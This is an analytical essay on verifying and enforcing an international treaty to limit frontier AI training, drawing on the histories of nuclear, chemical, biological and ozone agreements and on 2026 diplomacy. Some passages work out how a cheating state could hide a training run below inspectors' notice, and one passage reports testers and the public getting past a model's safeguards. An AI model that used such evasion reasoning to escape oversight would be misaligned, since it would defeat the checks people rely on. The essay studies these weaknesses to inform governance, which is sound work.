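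No state is known to have built a secret fuel plant while under the protocol, though Baker notes that this record is short and almost untested. Many countries have never accepted the protocol, and inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. But the system is cheap for what it does. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022. Last year its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

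### Chemical weapons, declared and undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to some of the civilian plants.

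Any member can also demand that the inspectors carry out a challenge inspection, at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspection. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

The destruction of declared weapons has gone well. According to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and American workers destroyed the last of it, a sarin-filled rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. But the total excludes anything a government failed to declare.

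International inspectors long suspected that Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons, but they couldn't settle the matter until Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, and had given up the stockpile it declared. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened places that inspectors could never enter before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found a large quantity of weapons that Assad's government had never declared. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

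Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. Britain accuses it of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 and poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020, and says it very probably killed him with a toxin in 2024. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* adds that Russian troops use riot control agents against Ukrainian forces. The treaty forbids using these agents as a method of warfare. Russia denies the accusations, and members have kept it off the OPCW's governing council since 2023.

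Laboratories can identify a poison after an attack, but inspectors who measure stockpiles in tonnes have little chance of finding the few grams needed for an assassination. A treaty that allows AI models below a certain size will have the same problem with anything dangerous that a small model can do.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and joined it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

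In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but they had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists accepted the official story. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. An American team that visited Sverdlovsk found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

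Inspectors would have made the programme harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it. Vaccine production was a plausible disguise, and Iraq hid nuclear work a few buildings away from inspectors. Members of the biological weapons treaty spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

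### Why inspection can make a state less safe

The American objection combined two fears that often conflict. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use them to explain why states agree to so few limits on weapons. Both sides in an arms race would usually be better off with the same balance of power at a lower cost. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they keep arming, because a state could let the other side inspect it.

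Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal must let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own side could use the information to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to bomb it. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible even if both sides want one.

Their mathematical model makes the first condition precise. When a state stays closed to inspectors, it will keep a deal only if

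δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

On the left, *S* is what the two sides together gain from the deal, which is the most the state could lose by breaking it. The bracket is the chance that its cheating is discovered. Secret arming succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and the new weapons then become obvious. If it doesn't succeed, the other side still detects it with probability τ. The right side is the gain from cheating, where *W* is what the state could get once armed, *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and *k* is the cost of arming. The factor δ reduces the value of anything that comes later.

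If δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *W* − *V* is 40 and *k* is 1, the state will comply as long as τ is at least 0.22. If spies and satellites can't raise τ that high, inspections might. But inspections may also improve the other side's prospects in a war, and if they improve them enough, that side will break the deal and attack.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that make up almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, and the most successful limits covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons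 that each side could watch from outside.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations, such as domestic politics or cost, but Iran has since provided a current example. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected sites there almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites, and Iran shut the inspectors out of most of them. For more than a year, inspectors haven't been able to verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

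Iran says its enemies used the inspectors' legal authority as a pretext for their attacks, which twice followed IAEA findings. Iran also has an interest in avoiding inspection, so this claim may be partly an excuse. But other governments will have noticed that near-daily inspections did not protect Iran from being bombed.

Well-designed inspection procedures can reduce the conflict between openness and security. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, each side put soft covers over the warheads on its missiles so that the other's inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The superpowers also came to trust verification in stages, beginning with satellites, then accepting inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range missiles in 1991.

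AI may make the conflict between transparency and security worse. If states relied on threats of sabotage, as in "mutual assured AI malfunction", saboteurs could use a list of declared data centres to find their targets. The superpowers could disclose their missile bases partly because they also had submarines that the other side couldn't find, but a data centre with 100,000 chips can't be hidden at sea.

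### Finding the chips

Baker concludes that inspectors could manage most of the foreseeable problems of an AI treaty, because states have solved similarly difficult problems in nuclear agreements. His conclusion covers only rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on two conditions. Engineers must first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments must set up a modest inspection system that they can strengthen quickly after a shock like the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

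The first step in verifying an AI treaty is to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a cheat could spread them over many buildings. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. A registry would record each new chip and its owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes requiring sellers to check who their customers are and record each chip transfer.

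The hardest chips to account for would be those that companies sold before the registry existed, including the ones smugglers have already taken to China. Inspectors could discover that chips were missing by comparing declarations with the manufacturers' sales records, but they still wouldn't know where those chips were.

A chip could also report its location. Several servers in known places send it a signal, and it returns a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives two thousandths of a second after a server sends its signal must come from within 300 kilometres of that server. The method can show roughly where a chip is without revealing the exact building, which would ease the fear of attack. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies from somewhere else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location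 software, so the method has reached at least the prototype stage.

### The smallest site that matters

The size of a suspicious site depends on the treaty's limit and the speed of the chips. Take MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 manages with 16-bit numbers at 40% of its maximum speed. A thousand chips would then need

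10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days.

Newer chips are faster, and developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which saves more time. Nvidia's B200, which became widely available in 2025, can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The table's figures are based on the chip running at half that speed, the same efficiency that Scher and colleagues use to estimate the cost of training runs.

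| Chip and method | Useful operations a second | Time for 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days | 965 | 79 |
| H100, 8-bit | 10¹⁵ | 12 days | 386 | 32 |
| B200, 8-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 5 days | 171 | 14 |

A cheat could therefore break the limit in a year with 14 B200s, which fit in two standard servers. A single server with eight of them would take about 21 months. It uses about 14 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles, which is too little for a satellite to detect. MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is equivalent to about seven B200s, so even one of these servers would exceed it.

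A higher limit makes the inspectors' job much easier. Under the Sanders–Casar bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations, the same cheat would need about 140 B200s for a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods designed for thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand B200s would do more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in two months, over 20 times MIRI's limit. MIRI's lower limit might be safer if everyone obeyed it, but inspectors would have to track chips almost one by one to enforce it.

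### What a declared data centre is doing

A very large declared data centre, with 100,000 B200 chips, could in theory do 10²⁴ operations in 74 minutes, so an inspector who came once a month would miss a run of that size. Someone would have to monitor the chips continuously.

One approach resembles nuclear accounting, with chip-hours in place of plutonium. The operator records what every chip does, inspectors verify the records, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden run. The 100,000-chip site could complete a run at MIRI's limit in 74 minutes, or 0.17% of a month, so its monthly accounts would need an error smaller than that to rule out a single run. A cheat who spread the run over a year could hide it in a much smaller error. A forbidden amount of computing could go unnoticed within the site's margin of error, as a forbidden amount of plutonium could at a large plant.

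Inspectors could verify the records by repeating part of the training. A developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code. The inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. By the same arithmetic as for nuclear containers, if 5% of the intervals were false, 45 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

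This would require a computer centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, and nobody has built one. Small differences in how chips calculate can also change the result slightly, and a skilled cheat might write code that passes the test while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list these among the unsolved problems.

Other methods monitor the chips from outside. Power meters could show whether a site is doing more computing than it has declared, and devices on the network cables could check whether the traffic between chips matches the declared work. Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Training on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions needs little communication outside a small group. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the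 outside. A data centre could then serve customers, and inspectors could be fairly confident, without reading anyone's code, that it wasn't taking part in a huge training run.

128 B200s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 40 days without any outside connection, so restricting such connections works better against large runs than against runs that barely exceed MIRI's limit.

### Asking the people who work there

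Inspectors could start interviewing staff at AI companies soon, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. The Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik told the West more about Soviet germ weapons than any satellite had. A frontier training run takes many engineers, any of whom might report a violation.

Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification. Three rely on people: interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside chips, devices on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. Each layer could eventually detect cheating largely without the others, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the layers based on people would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

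AI agents are reducing the number of people who need to know about a secret AI project. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so a government could run such a project with a small, carefully chosen staff. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. That would restore some of the protection lost when fewer people can report a violation, but the state running the project would control the training and could leave the refusal out.

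| Method | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Possible now | Inspectors need permission to enter |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Satellites and spying | In use for other treaties | They miss small sites, and spies can't easily show their evidence |
| Location signals from chips | Prototype | A stolen key can fake the location |
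| Secure chip modes for testing a secret model | On sale | They may not withstand a determined state |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposal that needs only minor changes to existing equipment | They don't stop smaller runs |
| Network devices and power sensors for verification | Proposal, using some existing parts | Engineers haven't tested them against cheats |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Proposal | It needs a computer centre that both sides trust |
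| Chips that stop after a set number of operations | Proposal | Existing chips lack the feature |

Baker's first condition from 2023 thus remains largely unmet. Scher and Thiergart think frequent inspections could make up for much of the missing technology. This is probably right technically, but states that can't rely on technology to protect their secrets will be less willing to let inspectors in.

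### What inspectors can't count

The more promising methods all depend on hardware, which inspectors can count. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could seal a data centre and watch its cables to stop anyone copying the file, but once a copy had left, they would have no way to count any further copies.

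A better algorithm is even easier to hide, because a researcher can carry the main idea in their head. Baker considers algorithms and data harder to track than chips, and his optimism doesn't extend to them.

Inspectors would struggle to establish that a model was safe even if a state handed it over. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that other experts can repeat and judge against an agreed standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models do not yet have a method that would convince all their colleagues, let alone a suspicious foreign government, that a model was safe.

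The difficulty of checking compliance limits what a treaty can guarantee. States could check a cap on very large training runs fairly well if they accepted intrusive inspections and paid to develop the missing verification technology. Checking MIRI's proposed ban on research would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. If a government broke that ban, other countries would probably learn of it years later from a defector, as they did with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

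## Getting states to join, stay and enforce the rule

No state has to sign a treaty, and inspectors can check only the states that let them in. Before accepting a limit on AI, the United States and China would each want to know what they would get in return and how they could leave if the deal went wrong.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. A state that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

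The Soviet government objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors early, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and would always have known how to make more. Countries friendly to Washington would also have had a majority in the authority. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy every existing one within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

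In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any offer.

A limit on training compute could also preserve a lead, because the country ahead would keep its better methods and experience. In 2026, though, the leading country is the one objecting. President Trump told reporters in September that China wants to stop American progress because the United States leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. James Lewis (2026) gives some grounds for this suspicion in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, where he recalls that China,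 in talks on conventional weapons, was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Both sides would probably accept matched steps, taken at the same time, more easily than any plan in which one side goes first.

### Reactors in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states incentives to give up the bomb. Article IV recognised their right to civilian nuclear power and committed members to share equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, every member, including the five nuclear powers, promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. An American promise of defence, made outside the treaty, gave some countries a further reason to join.

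The nuclear powers kept the first promise much better than the second. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals deeply after the Cold War, but none of the five has disarmed. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without bombs lost their best means of pressing the others to disarm. India, which considers the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel.

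Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries suspected "AI safety" of being another non-proliferation treaty, a way to keep them from a valuable technology. She thinks more of them now accept that safety needs discussing. Meanwhile, China this year announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a group of 38 countries meant to help developing countries build and use AI, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026).

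An AI treaty could offer its members computing power and access to strong models. This would be easier to supervise than a gift of reactors, since the supplier could run the model on its own machines and cut off any customer that misused it. But the offer is less attractive because anyone can already download models only months behind the best, and the United States and China don't need it. It might still bring in the many countries where a company could otherwise build a data centre to escape the rules.

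### Trade and aid in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and lost more each time another country joined.

Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay the added costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined and none has left. The drafters also protected the first countries to sign by having the protocol take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. That way, no country had to give up CFCs while the largest users kept using them.

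This is a much better record than any weapons treaty has, but CFCs were easier to control. A few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, whereas a government that gives up frontier AI has no substitute to buy. Countries that complied also didn't have to fear that a country outside the treaty would gain a military advantage by continuing to use CFCs.

Two parts of the design would still be useful. An AI treaty could take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, so neither would have to worry about being bound first. Members could also refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. The trade ban worked on countries that needed the members' goods, and every country that trains frontier models needs parts from abroad.

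### Bans without the largest armies

The countries that banned landmines had given up on getting everyone to agree. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only modest new rules in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban without the others. They signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. A similar process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined either treaty.

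Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The ban also affected some countries that didn't join. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades, although in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. Russia, which hasn't joined either, has used them heavily in Ukraine.

A ban without the great powers can work on a weapon that many armies own, such as landmines, because each army that gives it up makes some civilians safer. Frontier AI training is concentrated in the two countries least likely to join such a treaty, so a hundred other members would have almost nothing to give up. But those members could withhold access to their markets, while landmine campaigners had nothing comparable to withhold from the Russian army. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India,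 Japan, Brazil and the EU's members let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits.

### What happened when the threat returned

Five countries that border Russia have recently left the landmine treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. All five said that Russia's war against Ukraine had changed their defence needs.

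Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text doesn't allow for. Several members objected.

The landmine treaty has not collapsed, since more than 150 countries remain in it, but most of them are unlikely to be invaded. The members that left had a dangerous neighbour that had never accepted the ban. The treaty's rule against leaving in wartime did not stop them, because they feared an attack but were not yet at war. If an AI limit left out one capable rival, every other capable state would have the same reason to leave that Finland had.

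New START failed differently, since both rivals belonged to it. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty could not be extended again, because its ten-year term allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments made no binding agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

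New START had an expiry date, so it could end without either side breaking it or announcing its withdrawal. An expiry date makes a treaty easier to sign, because governments know the commitment will end. But it also makes renewal depend on relations between the members when the treaty expires, which may be during a war.

### Clauses for leaving and for finishing

| Treaty | How long it lasts | How a member leaves | What happened |
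|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until someone gives notice | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months' notice, with reasons | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Indefinitely | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States left in 2002 |
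| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Indefinitely | One year's notice, after an initial four years | Nobody has left |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Indefinitely | Six months' notice, with reasons, but not during a war | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months' notice, with reasons | It expired in 2026 |

A treaty without a withdrawal clause is hard to leave lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member needs the consent of all the other parties, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee can also justify leaving, but only in narrow circumstances.

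Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Ten years later it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't accept that it left lawfully, but their objections have had no visible effect on its weapons programme.

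These clauses deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead looked for clauses that state when that purpose has been achieved. He found none in the eight agreements or pairs of related agreements he examined, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer.

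Most of those treaties have little need for such a clause, since their members want weapons such as anthrax bombs banned permanently. But many supporters of an AI limit want it to last only until researchers know how to build advanced systems safely. A government that may be giving up a great deal of economic growth will want to know what would end the limit.

The obvious conditions for lifting the limit are hard to write into a treaty. The treaty could keep the limit until experts agree that the danger has passed, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, and companies with billions at stake would lobby those governments. It could instead require a period without serious AI incidents, but a good record with limited models is weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

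A practical test can also give the wrong result. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that made the first result its condition for relaxing a limit would have relaxed it too early.

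Finke recommends postponing the question with a five-year treaty that sets up a new organisation at the start. During those five years, the organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed on its proposals by the end, they could agree to extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse.

Finke takes the idea from the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to research and cooperation, and they agreed to binding cuts two years later in Montreal. Finke reverses the order for AI, with limits from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. This makes sense, but states would have to accept burdensome limits before anyone has said what would end them.

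The five-year term creates a different problem if the limit is a fixed amount of training compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a model that needs 243 times the permitted compute at the start of the term could be trained within the limit by the end. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone would not stop progress. To offset the efficiency gains, the organisation would have to keep lowering the limit while working out when to raise it.

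The default at the end is also risky. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and refuse the extension, and the treaty would end without that government having to withdraw. It would be better if the extra two years started automatically unless the members agreed otherwise. A government that wanted to race could still leave, but it would have to give notice and defend its reasons in public.

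### Four months' notice

Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a figure he derives from how quickly companies build data centres. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has been far behind and suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The country would still need a data centre to house them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the treaty by the time it ended.

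The outsider's head start, in months, is

*d* + *n* − *b*,

where *d* is the time members take to notice the project and decide to leave, *n* is the notice period and *b* is the building time. With no delay and four months for each of the others, the head start is zero. Any delay adds to it directly. If satellites spot the site after a month and governments argue for another, the outsider can start training two months before they can.

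The result depends even more on the size of the project. Finke assumes a limit about equal to one American data centre's share of a current frontier training run. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, so if the outsider needed one that large, members could take eight months to notice and decide without falling behind. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is far lower. A thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips could reach it in about five days, and an outsider could put them in an existing building. *b* would then be close to zero, and members would have to wait up to four months while the outsider trained freely. A low limit therefore needs a much shorter notice period or a reliable way to keep chips from outsiders.

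His scenario also leaves out a major member leaving. If China gave notice, it could spend the four-month notice period preparing and start a large training run the day its withdrawal took effect. The United States would have to give notice almost immediately for its own withdrawal to take effect at the same time. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so even a month or two of hesitation would matter.

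Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan's notice of withdrawal released all five navies on the same date, so none stayed bound after a rival had left. An AI treaty could likewise let every other member leave on the day the first departure took effect. One government could then end the whole agreement, but a limit that bound only one of two rivals would not have lasted anyway.

### Who would punish a violation

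If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, it can report the country to the Security Council. The Council's sanctions on North Korea, in place since 2006, have made its weapons programme more expensive but have not ended it. Any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions, so the Council could punish a small country for training a forbidden model, but not the United States or China. Baruch foresaw this problem and tried to remove the veto, which was one reason the Soviet Union rejected his plan.

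When a state breaks a treaty with a state of similar power, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too. The law of treaties permits this after a serious violation. This threat deters cheating when both sides would lose from a new arms race, but it is much less effective against a government that expects to win the race before its rival can respond.

Members of the Montreal Protocol mostly treated violations as problems to fix. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, it got a new timetable and foreign money to close its plants. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers and emissions fell. This approach suits a danger that builds up over decades, but it would be too slow if a model escaped during a secret training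 run.

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the hardware. In one proposal that Finke discusses, members would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop a violator by withholding them. Punishment would be immediate and nobody could veto it. But no government would give a rival the power to switch off computers that run its hospitals or its army, so the system would have to cover only separate clusters for large training runs. Finke assumes that no such system will exist and that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. If so, the treaty would hold only while its most powerful members still wanted it.

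### Where governments stood in late 2026

The UN Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio addressed it, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on common tests for models and report serious incidents to one another.

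Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", the administration's word for AI. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to regulate AI separately. He had rejected "centralized control" in almost the same terms a year earlier, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*.

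China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using a monopoly on technology to seek "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Beijing thus supports international rules in general, but Fu did not offer in his speech to limit Chinese training runs. Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

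Six days after the Council met, Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent board members to read the reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord.

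The support for outside auditors was new. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted the organisations best qualified to do this work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. The accord also leaves room to turn its steps into law. Until Congress passes such a law, a foreign government has no reason to rely on those steps, since a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever keeping it hurts its business.

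The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries signed soon after the 22 leaders called for a possible UN institution. At a follow-up meeting in October, the leaders discussed sharing reports of AI incidents. Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme, and he wants it to include near misses, which airlines already report. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Alexander Stubb, Finland's president and one of the organisers, would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN. He doesn't insist that it be part of the UN, because he fears that some governments would reject it for that reason alone.

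The president of the European Commission signed too. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Channel NewsAsia, which carried the story. Her view is hard to reconcile with a call for a new institution, and even harder to reconcile with the Act's exemption for most research before a product reaches the market.

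The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has at the UN. After Trump and Xi met in September, they announced a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

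On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and nobody has said what counts as a major action. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi more vaguely, as wanting AI to remain under human control.

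During the same visit, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not permit "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that his government had also just tightened controls on technology exports to China. The two governments are willing to discuss accidents, which neither wants, but they have not begun to discuss limits on what either may build.

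### Standards before a treaty

Lewis, who writes specifically about AI and biological weapons, thinks that calls for an agreement are "disconnected from reality". He sets three conditions: the main powers must see the same danger, agree that it needs action, and keep the number of negotiators small. He would keep the talks out of the UN and not let companies take part as equals, though he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to demand seats beside the United States and China.

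In August 2026, Lewis judged that China was unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States. The September agreement makes that look too pessimistic. His point about shared danger has held up better, because a president who promises not to put "brakes" on AI evidently doesn't fear it as Kennedy and Khrushchev feared nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis.

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want experts to use the US–China talks to compare testing methods and ways to reduce risks. They would not treat the talks as arms control, and would leave out binding commitments and arguments about chip exports. Such talks could continue even while relations were bad, and would help each side understand what the other means by a dangerous model. But they would not restrain a government that understood the danger and went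 ahead anyway.

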